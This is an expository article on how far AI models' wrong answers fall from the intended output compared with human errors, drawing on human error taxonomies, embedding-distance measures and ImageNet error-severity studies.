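# How far AI models' errors fall from the intended behaviour, compared with human errors

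## What makes an error near or far

A wrong answer from a person or an AI model can be close to the right one or far from it. In one Dutch word puzzle, the solver gets three clues (a football coach, an alcoholic drink, a profession) and has to find the one word that fits all of them. The answer is *advocaat*, which is the surname of the football coach Dick Advocaat, a drink something like eggnog, and the Dutch word for a lawyer. The wrong answer *kardinaal* (cardinal) would fit the drink and the profession but not the coach, *bier* (beer) would fit only the drink, and *fiets* (bicycle) would fit none of the clues. The puzzle comes from *The Shared Word* (2026), in which van Noord and Voors sorted the wrong answers of several language models and one human solver by hand into classes roughly like these.

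The *target* is the answer or action that whoever set the task wanted, here *advocaat*. *Error distance* is how far a wrong output is from the target in meaning, on a stated scale. In the puzzle, the scale can be the number of clues an answer misses, so the three answers are at distances 1, 2 and 3. A wrong output close to the target is a *near miss*, and one with little relation to it is a *far error*. The difference matters to people who check AI models' work, because most ways of checking work developed in response to human mistakes. They want to know whether models' errors are farther from the target than human errors, and whether that changes as models become more capable.

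*The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) uses "near miss" differently, to mean that a model gets an open question wrong but picks the right option when the same question is multiple choice. By that definition, 60% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, are near misses. The figure shows how often the model could recognise the right answer, but the wrong answers it gave may have been close or absurd.

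### Four questions about the same errors

Researchers can compare human and machine errors to answer any of four questions, and readers easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Two systems with the same accuracy may fail on the same photographs or on entirely different ones. The usual measure of this overlap is *error consistency*, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) brought to the comparison of people and image classifiers. It is how much more often two systems fail on the same trials than expected by chance, expressed as Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between raters.

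Error distance is how far a wrong answer lies from the target. Error consistency does not measure this distance, because it records each answer only as right or wrong.

Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, imagine two classifiers of almost equal accuracy, one of which mistakes bears for cats while the other mistakes bears for books. To capture the difference, they propose *misclassification agreement*, which measures how often two systems choose the same wrong answer when both fail on a trial, beyond what chance would produce. They compare this to marking an exam, where two students who keep choosing the same wrong options may well share a misunderstanding that a teacher could not detect from their marks alone. However, systems can agree and still make far errors, as when two classifiers both mistake the same bears for books and the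 same cats for ladders.

Some scores combine which inputs models get wrong with which wrong answers they give. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two language models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one of them is wrong. A low score can mean that the models fail on different questions, or that they give different wrong answers to the same questions. The paper therefore also reports the two parts separately, as joint failure and error agreement.

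A model asked the same question thirty times may give the same wrong answer every time or a dozen different ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call the consistent part of the error bias and the scattered part variance, and define *error-incoherence* as the share that comes from variance. They point out that bias exists only relative to a target. The same is true of distance, so an error can be near or far only where some answer counts as right.

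Three invented systems show how these questions come apart. Each system names four photographs, and each photograph comes up twice.

| Photograph | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | dog, dog | spoon, teapot | bear, bear |
| Cat | fox, fox | ladder, carpet | cat, cat |
| Chair | chair, chair | chair, chair | stool, stool |
| Bus | bus, bus | bus, bus | truck, truck |

Systems A, B and C are all 50% accurate. A and B fail on exactly the same photographs, so their error consistency is perfect, but they never give the same wrong name. A makes near errors and repeats them, while B makes far errors and does not repeat them. A and C both make near errors and repeat them, but they never fail on the same photograph, so they have no shared failures on which to compare wrong answers.

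The pattern of A and C is a current problem in research on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Clinicians show patients pictures to name and sort the wrong names by type. In earlier work, researchers deliberately damaged AI models until they made each type of error about as often as a given patient. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) observe in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* that a model can reproduce a patient's proportions exactly while failing on an unrelated set of pictures. A match in the mix of near and far errors is therefore weak evidence that two systems fail for the same reasons.

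### Yardsticks

Error distance needs a scale, and the choice of scale can decide the result. Researchers mostly use one of four.

For photographs, the distance of an error is usually measured on a category tree, in which narrow classes sit under broader ones up to a single root. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, define *mistake severity* as the height of the lowest category that contains both the predicted and the true class. Mistaking a tabby for a Persian cat scores low because "cat" covers both, while mistaking a tabby for a teapot scores high because only a category near the root covers both. The scale is roughly logarithmic, since the number of classes under a category grows exponentially with its height. In a full binary tree, for example, a rise in severity from 6 to 7 doubles the number of classes under the shared category.

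A weakness of this measure is that somebody has to supply the tree. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, note that earlier work treated every link in the tree as equally important, though some links may matter more than others. Heights from different trees also can't be compared directly, so a higher mean height on one tree does not show that the mistakes were worse. Bertinetto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on two collections of photographs. Its errors had a mean height of 6.97 on the collection whose tree has 13 levels, and 2.43 on a collection of living things whose tree has 8.

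Free text has no ready-made tree, so many researchers use *embeddings* instead. A text embedding model converts a sentence into a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, the coordinates of a point. Training moves texts with similar meanings closer together and others further apart. The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two points as seen from the origin, which equals 1 when both lie in the same direction. It takes little compute and works on any pair of texts.

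Embedding distance works badly where a small change in wording makes a large change in meaning, which is where a good measure is most needed. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) give the example of two clinical notes, one recording a blood pressure of 120/80 and the other 180/110. The notes are worded almost identically, but only the second patient is in danger. The researchers tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, with a 20% stake and a 5% stake as the candidate answers. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

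Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, found much the same with physical quantities. Both of the models they examined most closely place "2.5 meters" nearer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the strings look more alike. Across the 24 models they tested, the highest rank correlation between a model's similarities and the true distances was about 0.50 (1 would be perfect), and larger models showed no clear advantage.

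Embedding models can also rate a sentence as more similar to its negation than to a paraphrase. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares a headline about polar bear DNA and obesity with a paraphrase, which human raters had scored 0.96 out of 1 for similarity, and with a version containing "not". Eight of nine models scored the negated version as closer, one of them by 0.94 to 0.82, and the ninth scored the two equally. Negation is probably not the worst case. In *ALEE* (2026), a test of embedding models across many languages, it was the easiest of four small changes of meaning to detect, easier than swapping who did what to whom or replacing a word with its opposite.

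Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that, for a family of simple linear models, cosine similarity can be arbitrary, depending on technical training choices unrelated to meaning. It is less clear how far this extends to large embedding models. At a minimum, a short embedding distance is poor evidence that a wrong answer was nearly right, especially if the answer depends on a number or a "not".

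Another way to measure an error's distance is to count the edits that would turn a correct program into one that produces the error. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, did this for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They started with a short program that carries out the correct rule, then had a language model search for changes to a few lines that would make the program produce a person's wrong grid. Where the search succeeded, the wrong answer was on average 2.84 changed lines from the correct program. This method is useful because it measures distance in the rule the solver may have followed, and a small slip in the rule can change every cell of the grid.

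The number of edits depends on the reference program, and many different programs carry out the same rule. Several altered programs often produce the same wrong grid. Edits also differ in how much they affect the program. In one puzzle, changing one line made fourteen others irrelevant.

The larger problem is that the average of 2.84 covers only the middle of the range. The search allowed at most eight changed lines and reproduced only 49.1% of the human errors. The rest have no distance, and they presumably include the farthest errors. At the near end, LeGris and colleagues had already discarded most grids that differed from the correct one by only one or two cells, as likely mis-clicks.

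The remaining option is to ask people to rate similarity. The standard rating scale for sentence pairs, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, gives 0 to texts on different topics, 0.4 to texts that share some details, 0.8 to texts that differ only in unimportant details and 1 to texts that are completely equivalent. Cao objects that the scale rests mainly on topic and doesn't account for negation. For example, "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" have exactly the same topic. Raters also need to know which kind of similarity counts. In picture naming, "dog" is close to "cat" in meaning and "mat" is close to it in sound, and clinicians record the two as different types of error because they indicate different faults. Error distance as defined above concerns meaning, so "dog" is the nearer error. Human judgments also take time and money, so studies that rely on them tend to be small.

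### Distance and harm

*Harm severity* is how much damage an error would do, in the judgment of experts. None of the four yardsticks measures it.

If an infant needs 0.5 milligrams of morphine and a model writes 5 milligrams, only the decimal point is wrong. The error is near by any of the measures above, but it could kill the child. A pancake recipe would be much further from the intended output but less dangerous, because a nurse could not inject it.

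Researchers sometimes conflate an error's distance in a category tree with the harm it does. Bertinetto and colleagues introduce the subject with a self-driving car, for which mistaking a lamppost for a tree is tolerable but mistaking a person for a tree is not. That is certainly true of the harm. But WordNet, the database of word relations behind the ImageNet category tree, groups people and trees together as organisms and lampposts with artefacts, so the more dangerous error is the nearer one when measured by height in the category tree.

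Swapping the predicted and true classes can also change an error's harm without changing its distance. A car that mistakes a tree for a person brakes unnecessarily, but one that mistakes a person for a tree may not brake at all. Methods that weight errors by severity can represent this difference with a cost matrix, a table that gives a separate number for each combination of predicted and true class. Karthik and colleagues fill theirs with heights in the class tree, which makes it symmetric, so a designer concerned about harm would need different values.

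### Error rate, mean distance and their product

Even with a yardstick settled, "how far off is this system?" has more than one answer. One can average the distance over the errors only, or over all tasks, with correct answers counted as zero. A simple formula links the two:

expected distance per task = error rate × mean distance of the errors

The mean distance of a model's errors can rise when the model improves and fall when it gets worse. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and makes 10 errors, 6 at distance 1 and 4 at distance 8. The distances add up to 38, so the mean distance of the errors is 3.8 and the expected distance per task is 0.38. If five of the near errors disappear and nothing else changes, the distances of the remaining five errors add up to 33 and their mean rises to 6.6. If the original model instead makes ten more errors at distance 1, the mean falls to 48/20, or 2.4.

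| | Errors in 100 tasks | Far errors | Mean distance of errors | Expected distance per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 | 4 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| Five near errors removed | 5 | 4 | 6.6 | 0.33 |
| Ten near errors added | 20 | 4 | 2.4 | 0.48 |

Something like the bottom row has happened in practice. Bertinetto and colleagues' ordinary network, tested on the larger of their two trees, was wrong on 31.58% of images at a mean height of 6.97, or 2.20 per image. They also trained a version with "soft labels", which give partial credit for classes close to the true one. Its errors had a lower mean height, 6.62, but it was wrong on 37.29% of images, so its distance per image rose to 2.47. Karthik and colleagues examined the whole distribution of errors from such methods and found that the severe mistakes largely remained and the networks had mostly added mild ones. The mean falls whenever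 the added errors are, on average, nearer than the existing ones.

Their remedy was to average the distance over all images, which ranks the three models in the invented example correctly. But this expected distance falls whenever a model makes fewer errors, even if the remaining errors are as far from the correct answer as before. In Bertinetto and colleagues' data, it tracked the plain error rate almost perfectly, so it reveals little about the *kind* of error a model makes.

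A claim about how errors change with *scale* (model size, training data or training compute) has to specify the quantity being measured. If larger models mainly make fewer near misses, their errors become rarer and, on average, farther from the target, while the number of far errors per hundred tasks stays the same. Errors would then improve with scale when measured by frequency, worsen when measured by average distance, and stay the same when measured by the number of far errors.

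## Kinds of human error and how far each strays

Psychologists have collected human errors since at least 1895, when Meringer and Mayer published a large set of slips of the tongue. Psychologists mostly sorted these errors by cause and seldom measured how far a wrong word or action fell from the right one. The distances therefore have to be inferred from their categories and examples, and from a few laboratory tasks in which the experimenter records every answer.

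### Slips, lapses and planning mistakes

The best-known classification comes from the British psychologist James Reason. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes a working definition of an error as any planned sequence of mental or physical activities that misses its goal for reasons other than chance. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (Reason, 2008) sorts errors by whether the actions went as planned. Errors in which they did not are *slips* (the right plan carried out wrongly) or *lapses* (a forgotten step or intention). Errors in which the actions went as planned but missed the goal are *planning mistakes*, because the plan itself was wrong.

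In one of Reason's medical examples, a doctor makes a slip by writing 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5. A doctor who believed 5 milligrams was the right dose would have made a planning mistake, but the prescription would be identical. The type of error therefore doesn't determine how far it strays, and nobody can tell the type from the output alone.

The most detailed account of slips is Norman's (1981) *Categorization of Action Slips*, which examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. He proposed that skilled action runs on *schemas*, organised pieces of know-how that can each direct part of an action. An intention such as "drive home" activates a top-level schema, which activates others for steering, braking and following the route. Each of these fires when it is active enough and the situation matches its trigger well enough. A very active schema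 can fire even when the match is poor.

Norman's example is a drive to the fish shop, which follows almost the same route as the drive home. The driver needs one extra schema to fire at the turning. If that schema has faded by then, the driver follows the usual route and arrives home without fish.

On this theory, a slip can start when a person forms an intention, when schemas are activated or when they are triggered. The examples below come from Norman's collection.

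| Kind of slip | Intended | Done | What the two shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention too loosely specified | Put the lid on the sugar bowl | Put it on a coffee cup | Size of the opening |
| Capture by a stronger habit | Count pages past ten | Counted "Jack, Queen, King" | The numbers up to ten |
| Intrusion from the surroundings | Dial the secretary's number | Dialled the number of the room being assigned | Both numbers belonged to the call |
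| Association | Name the Palomar observatory | Named the Lick observatory | Both are Californian observatories |
| Steps in the wrong order | Eat some croutons, pay with a banknote | Put the banknote in the mouth | Both hands were moving at once |
| Thought turned into speech | Answer "Good morning" | Answered "Thirty-three" | Timing (the runner was counting steps) |

Almost all of these errors resemble the target in some way, but often not in meaning. Another of Norman's informants threw a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket. Both are open containers of about the same shape, so the error is close to the target in shape but far from it in purpose. Norman himself once told a conference that a paper revealed nothing of the "reputation" of the information, when he meant "representation". Both words are nouns that begin and end alike, but they have little else in common.

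Planning mistakes need a different theory, and Reason took much of his from Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at a Danish nuclear laboratory, as Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) recounts. Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) distinguished three levels of performance. Skill-based behaviour, such as riding a bicycle, runs smoothly without conscious control. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored procedure. In knowledge-based behaviour, no procedure fits, so the person has to work out a plan from their understanding of how the system functions. Reason assigned slips and lapses to the skill-based level and divided planning mistakes between the other two. In a rule-based mistake, a person misapplies a good rule or applies a bad one. In a knowledge-based mistake, they improvise a wrong solution in a new situation.

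People often stay on the rule-based level too long. Rasmussen cites the congressional testimony of operators from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which suffered a partial meltdown in 1979. One of them, Frederick, saw a high level on a gauge and concluded that the system held too much water, but the reactor was losing coolant. He was interpreting the gauge according to emergency procedures whose designers had not anticipated this accident. His diagnosis was very close to the truth in topic, since it concerned the amount of water in the system, but it was the opposite of what was happening.

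### Falling back on the familiar

Reason thinks that one principle shapes nearly all human errors. Errors arise when mental processes are *underspecified*, meaning that they lack something needed for correct performance, such as attention, knowledge, a clear view or a memory. The mind then fills the gap with a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context.

Reason's slides for aviators, *Decision Making in the Real World*, describe two automatic search processes. *Similarity matching* searches memory for patterns that resemble the present situation. *Frequency gambling* favours whichever candidate has come up most often. A third process, conscious inference, can overrule both, but it is slow, effortful and limited in capacity.

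Reason demonstrated the effect by asking who said that the lamps were going out all over Europe. He predicted most of the audience would think of Winston Churchill. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914, said it. Similarity matching limits the candidates to British statesmen who spoke gravely about war, and frequency gambling picks the one people quote most.

Context can strengthen the pull of a familiar answer. In a children's game that Reason describes, one player asks questions whose answers are "oak", "croak", "joke", "cloak" and "smoke", then asks "What do you call the white of an egg?" Most people say "yolk" because the rhyme has primed them, the correct word, "albumen", is rare, and "yolk" goes with "egg" far more often.

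Both of these answers are near misses, but the mechanism does not always keep human errors close to the target. It pulls the answer towards a familiar response, so the error will be near if the closest familiar response is a neighbour of the target. If the situation merely looks like one in which the person usually does something else, the same mechanism can produce an error that has nothing to do with the goal. The mechanism predicts that an error will make sense in the context, but the error may not be nearly right.

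### Proportions

Collections of everyday slips can't show how common near errors are. Norman refused to give percentages for his collection, saying they would mislead because observers choose what to write down, the records are incomplete, and it is sometimes hard to decide what counts as an error. Far errors may be overrepresented because odd slips make good stories. There is also a bias against recording them, because a slip that nobody understands is hard to classify.

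When speakers say the wrong word, it is nevertheless usually of the same grammatical type as the word they intended. Norman's table of slips from loosely specified intentions contains five spoken ones, and all five fit this pattern, including "English" for "Russian", "Chicago" for "Amsterdam" and "pencil" for "coin". Dell's *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Retrieval in Sentence Production* (1986) offers an explanation. The intended word passes activation to words related to it in meaning or sound, and sometimes one of these is more active when the speaker selects a word. If the sentence has a slot for a noun, the wrong word is nearly always a noun too.

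Memory Key's *action slips* summarises five surveys, with more than 1,700 respondents, about calling family members by the wrong name. The wrong name usually came from the same category of relationship, as when a parent calls one son by the other's name.

Researchers can count errors properly in picture naming and mental arithmetic. In the 1990s, Dell and colleagues asked healthy adults to name a standard set of drawings. The adults got about 97% right. Most of their errors were names of related things, and unrelated names were rare.

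The standard figures for arithmetic come from Campbell and Graham's *Mental Multiplication Skill* (1985). Adults got just under 8% of simple multiplication problems wrong. About 79% of the wrong answers were correct for another problem that shared a number with the original, such as 63 (7 × 9) for 7 × 8. Most of the rest were also products from the multiplication tables.

A figure like 79% should be compared with chance, because such neighbours are common. The problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9 have 31 different answers. For 7 × 8, 30 of these are wrong, and 14 of the 30 belong to a problem that includes a 7 or an 8. Someone who picked wrong answers at random from the tables would hit a neighbour 47% of the time, and someone who picked any whole number up to 81 would do so about 18% of the time. The share of human errors that are neighbours is well above both rates. Neighbours are near in the tables,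 not necessarily in value. For example, 14 is a neighbour of 7 × 8 but only a quarter of the correct product.

These tasks are easy and short, and each resembles many well-learned ones, so they suit the familiar-response mechanism very well. The 79% figure is therefore not a safe estimate for errors in a legal brief or a building plan.

They also leave out omissions, which Reason argues are probably the most common type of human error, since a person can miss a step while planning, remembering, acting or checking. A forgotten step produces no wrong output to compare with the target in meaning. On an edit scale it would count as a single missing line, whether the line was "add salt" or "lower the landing gear".

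### When human errors are far

Capture slips, in which a strong habit replaces the intended action, are the largest group of exceptions. Reason estimates that they make up about 40% of all absent-minded slips. He describes them as complete, well-organised sequences that recognisably belong to another activity. In 1890, William James reported the classic case of absent-minded people who went upstairs to dress for dinner, took off one garment after another and got into bed.

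Going to bed instead of going to dinner is far from the intended goal, but the steps taken are close to the intended ones, because the room, the clothes and the first few movements are the same. Reason found such overlap to be typical. The activity done by mistake is usually a recent and frequent one that shares locations, movements and objects with the intended activity, so an onlooker who knows the person's habits can often guess what happened.

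Slips that swap two objects can end just as far from the goal. Reason quotes a story from *The Spectator* of 1711 in which Will Honeycombe picks up an odd pebble to give to a friend, then takes out his watch to check the time. A little later he throws the watch into the Thames and carefully puts the pebble in his pocket, making both movements he intended but with the objects swapped.

Illness produces stranger errors. Some people with brain damage or severe memory loss sincerely describe events that never happened, which neurologists call *confabulation*. Many confabulations are real memories moved to the wrong time, as when a long-retired patient says he is due at the office, but others are fantastical. Aphasia can make people say words unrelated to the ones they intended, or strings of sounds that aren't words.

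It is less clear how tiredness and time pressure affect how far errors stray. Reason writes that fatigue, fear, heat and noise are neither necessary nor sufficient for an error but make one more likely, which concerns only the error rate. A tired person may just make more near misses, in which case the mean distance of the errors would stay the same or fall. Knowledge-based mistakes are more likely to spread out. Reason notes that they take a wide variety of forms, as one would expect when people have no familiar responses to fall back on.

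In safety work, a "near miss" is an event that could have caused harm but did not, however wrong the action was. In human errors too, harm is a poor guide to how far the action strayed from what was intended, and Reason warns against assuming that a disaster must come from an enormous blunder. In 1982, a bus driver in Wales drove his route exactly as usual, but in a double-decker instead of his normal single-decker. He took it under a low railway bridge, and six people died.

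### Applying the taxonomies to language models

The idea of comparing human errors with those of a machine is older than language models. In *A design for a fallible machine* (1990), a chapter of his book *Human Error*, Reason asks what kind of information-handling machine would be right most of the time but occasionally make the errors typical of people. Rasmussen had already set a similar standard, judging computer programs offered as theories of human thought by whether they break down where people do. In his view, a program's successes do not validate it, because the behaviour of a successful adaptive system mostly reflects the demands of the task.

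Early large language models made errors that look much like frequency gambling. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued that systems trained to predict the next word should do worse when the correct answer is improbable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. One of their tests used a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so decoding an unlikely sentence takes the same steps as decoding a likely one. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was probable text and 13% when it was improbable. It also did better with a shift of thirteen places, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts.

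GPT-4's error resembles the Churchill answer in that a frequent response displaces a correct but rarer one, but the resemblance is somewhat loose. Reason's default sets in when a mental process lacks something it needs, whereas the cipher gave GPT-4 all the information required. If we say that GPT-4's own decoding process was underspecified even though the task was not, almost any error would count as underspecification, and the principle would no longer predict much. The drift towards probable text also doesn't guarantee a near miss, because swapping one rare word for a common one can leave a fluent sentence that means something else entirely.

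GPT-4 is several generations old, and models now usually write out intermediate steps before they answer. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* They found large improvements, especially on rare versions of common tasks. However, o1 still did better when the correct answer was probable text, and it tended to use more reasoning steps when it was not. This fits Reason's account fairly well, since slow, step-by-step inference reduces the bias towards familiar answers without removing it. Because o1 is an early reasoning model, the result is better evidence of the direction of change than of the size of the effect in current models.

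The category of slips is harder to apply to language models. Rasmussen points out that an event is an error only relative to an intended state or a purpose, which the user's request can supply for a language model. But calling the error a *slip* requires knowing what the actor intended. Norman recorded his own cases immediately after they happened and tried to note what the person had been thinking, because he could not have classified them otherwise.

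People can usually supply this information, because they remember what they intended and can compare it with what they did. An informant quoted by Sellen and Norman (1992), in *The Psychology of Slips*, meant to lock a door without putting the chain on, but put it on while thinking that this was not what he or she wanted to do. The comparison sometimes fails. One driver in Norman's collection wanted a passenger to adjust the wing mirror but kept asking for the "window" to be adjusted, through several rounds of confusion. Norman attributes this to the driver checking whether the word came out properly rather than whether it was the right word. The error was still a slip, because the driver had the mirror in mind.

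For a language model, the nearest equivalent of an intention is a plan that it writes down before acting. Suppose a coding agent writes that it will delete a temporary folder and then deletes the folder with the source code. That looks like a slip, whereas if the agent had planned to delete the source code, it would look like a planning mistake. But the plan is also output and may not be what determined the action, and when there is no written plan, there is no basis for telling slips from planning mistakes. Models sometimes correct themselves halfway through an answer, much as one of Norman's speakers said "the Rockebrothers, uh, the Rockefeller Brothers Foundation". This shows that later text can depend on a check of earlier text, but not that the model had the right answer in mind when it wrote the wrong one.

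Classifications that rely only on the form of the wrong answer avoid this problem. Clinicians can sort picture-naming errors by meaning or sound without knowing what the speaker intended beyond naming the picture, which is why Yang and colleagues could apply the same categories to language models. Norman saw little value in sorting errors by outward form because it doesn't reveal much about the mechanism behind them. That limitation matters less for measuring distance, which requires only the target and the answer.

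## Distance between wrong and right labels in image recognition

Image recognition is well suited to measuring error distance because its best-known test, ImageNet, has classes arranged in a category tree. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and its classes come from WordNet. The usual version has 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to kitchen equipment. A network's *top-1 accuracy* is the share of photographs for which its first choice matches the label.

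*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) describes two mistakes by one large network that show how severity works on this tree. A mistake's severity is the height of the lowest category that contains both the right and wrong labels, and a category's height is the number of links from it down to the farthest class below it. The network labelled a kuvasz as a Great Pyrenees, another big white guard dog. WordNet lists both breeds under "working dog", only a few links above them, so the severity is low. The network also labelled a picture of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. Dough is a food and a jigsaw puzzle is an artefact, and the lowest category that contains both is "physical entity", at the top of the tree, so the severity is the height of the whole tree.

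### Fewer errors, much the same mix

Bertinetto and colleagues applied this measure to a series of well-known ImageNet networks. Newer networks made far fewer errors than older ones, but the severity of the errors had stayed "fairly unchanged". To check whether the make-up of ImageNet alone could explain this pattern, the researchers also measured the severity of confusing randomly paired photographs, and found a substantially different distribution.

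If a network makes half as many errors and the mix of near and far errors stays the same, it also makes half as many far errors. But the unchanged mix is evidence against the idea that networks improve by getting rid of far errors first, which would leave mostly near misses.

For years, few researchers looked at this mix. The organisers of the annual ImageNet contest originally scored entries by both tree distance and accuracy, but they dropped the tree score after 2011 because it ranked the entries in the same order. This was to be expected, since the tree score was an average over all photographs. Bertinetto and colleagues suspect that one reason severity did not improve is that hardly anyone was training networks to take the relations between classes into account.

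Karthik and colleagues object that a network's mean error severity improves if it simply makes additional mild errors. This objection applies less to the historical trend, because the newer networks made fewer mistakes and Bertinetto and colleagues compared whole distributions.

Karthik and colleagues also showed that severity depends partly on the rule for choosing an answer from a network's probabilities. The usual rule picks the most probable class, but they picked the class with the lowest expected severity. Suppose a network gives a photograph a 40% chance of showing a rose, 35% a bus and 25% a car. On a small tree where bus and car meet at height 1 and both meet the rose at height 2, the expected severity is 1.2 for "rose" (0.6 × 2) and 1.05 for "bus" (0.25 × 1 + 0.4 × 2). Their rule therefore picks "bus", although "rose" is more likely to be right.

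Karthik and colleagues proved that this rule never changes a network's answer when the network gives one class a probability above 50%, whatever the tree. Switching to another class adds the distance between the two if the favoured class is right and saves at most that distance if it is wrong, so switching would increase the expected distance from the right label. They found that modern networks give one class more than 50% on a significant number of photographs, and the rule can't reduce the distance of any errors on those photographs.

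### Errors that were not errors

Bertinetto and colleagues counted any answer that differed from ImageNet's single label as a mistake, but many of those labels are wrong or incomplete. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabelled the photographs that researchers use for testing, with suggestions from AI models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, 33.3% of the photographs showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

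Even when the label names something in the picture, it may not be what a person would name. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, looked at 2,156 photographs with several objects. For 650 of them, most annotators chose a different main object from the one on the label. Networks trained on ImageNet often predicted the official label, presumably because they had learned how its images tend to be labelled. General-purpose models have had less chance to learn this. Volkov and colleagues found that using the new labels raised accuracy by up to 1.2% for networks trained on labelled images and by 5–6% for language models that accept images. The old labels therefore probably made the language models look worse than they were.

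Vasudevan and colleagues tested a network with 3 billion parameters and 89.5% top-1 accuracy on 20,000 photographs for which earlier researchers had recorded all the valid labels they could find. The network made 676 apparent mistakes. Five reviewers examined each one, discussed disagreements and sometimes searched the web for evidence. For example, the network had labelled a yellow car "taxi", though the car had no obvious taxi markings. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and concluded that the network was right. In total, they judged 298 of the 676 answers to be correct, unclear or marked wrong because of a faulty label, which left 378 real mistakes.

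Bad labels can also distort the trend in severity. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph labelled "ox" that also contains a barn and a fence. A network that answers "barn" is right, but scored against the original label, it has mistaken an animal for a building, one of the most severe errors possible. Such cases make up a growing share of apparent errors as networks improve, up to 60% in the paper's data.

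Mistakes in the labels could hide a real improvement in error severity. Suppose an older network makes 40 apparent errors. Thirty are real, with a mean severity of 6, and 10 are correct answers that the labels miss, with a mean severity of 9. A newer network makes 12 apparent errors. Six are real, with a mean severity of 4.5, and six are correct answers that the labels miss, again with a mean severity of 9. The mean severity of the apparent errors is 6.75 for both networks, although the newer network's real errors are much closer to the correct labels.

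These figures are invented, and the distortion could also go the other way. Volkov and colleagues corrected one label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", two snakes that look nearly identical to non-experts. Under the original label, a network that correctly answered "sidewinder" would be counted as making a very near error. Recomputing Bertinetto and colleagues' distributions on corrected labels would show which effect is larger.

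### What counts as severe

Peychev and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion than Bertinetto and colleagues. They wrote a program to sort errors and ran it on 962 models. The program first counts every answer that is valid under the fuller labels as correct, then checks each remaining error against possible explanations, starting with the mildest.

The mildest explanation for an error is that the network confused two similar classes, such as a cornet and a French horn. To detect this, the researchers sorted most of the classes into 161 groups, each containing classes that an untrained person might mix up. Next, the picture may show something that has no ImageNet class, and the network may have chosen the closest available class, as when it called a chinchilla a hamster. The object may also be an unusual example of its class. Finally, the network may have named something that often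 appears alongside the true object, such as a ski in a picture of someone in a ski mask. Errors that fit none of these explanations are "model failures", which the researchers treat as severe.

The share of errors that were model failures fell as accuracy rose. For living things, the decline was fairly steady. For artefacts it was slow at first, then about three times as fast once accuracy passed roughly 93% on the fuller labels, or 80% on the original ones. Larger models did better overall, but at a given accuracy the share of failures depended little on model size. Models trained on more images, however, had a smaller share of failures at the same accuracy.

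However, an error that the program can explain may still be far from the correct label. If a network answers "ox" for a barn with no animals in it, the program counts the error as explained if oxen and barns often appear together. Errors of this kind make up a larger share of the mistakes on artefacts as accuracy rises, up to 15% for the best models. Some of the fall in unexplained failures may therefore be a shift towards errors that are just as far from the correct label but easier to explain.

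Vasudevan and colleagues used a different standard, calling a mistake *major* if someone who understood the class definitions would find it obviously incorrect, and *minor* if the error was subtler. By that standard, 40.7% of their network's 378 real mistakes were major. Peychev and colleagues' program classed only 16.4% of the same mistakes as model failures.

The panel also reviewed Greedy Soups, a slightly better model with a top-1 accuracy of 90.9%. It made 249 real mistakes, of which 35.7% were major. Major mistakes fell from about 155 to 89, but the change in their share of real mistakes was not statistically significant. With so few errors, a rough calculation suggests the true change in share could be anywhere from a rise of 3 percentage points to a fall of 13. This range is consistent with both no change and the decline that Peychev and colleagues found.

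Distance in the WordNet tree agrees only loosely with human judgment. In a comparison by Vasudevan and colleagues, reviewers judged 80.9% of the errors between classes with the same parent to be confusions of similar things, but they said the same of 54.3% of the errors between classes three levels apart. The reviewers considered even the difference between "goblet" and "vase", which are four levels apart, a fine distinction.

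| | What counts as severe | Labels | Models | Share of severe errors as accuracy rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertinetto and colleagues | A high common category in WordNet | Original, one per photograph | Well-known networks up to 2019 | About the same |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | Obviously wrong to an informed person | Several per photograph, rechecked by hand | Two models from 2022 | 40.7% to 35.7%, not significant |
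| Peychev and colleagues | No explanation found by the program | Several per photograph | 962 models | Falls, faster at high accuracy |

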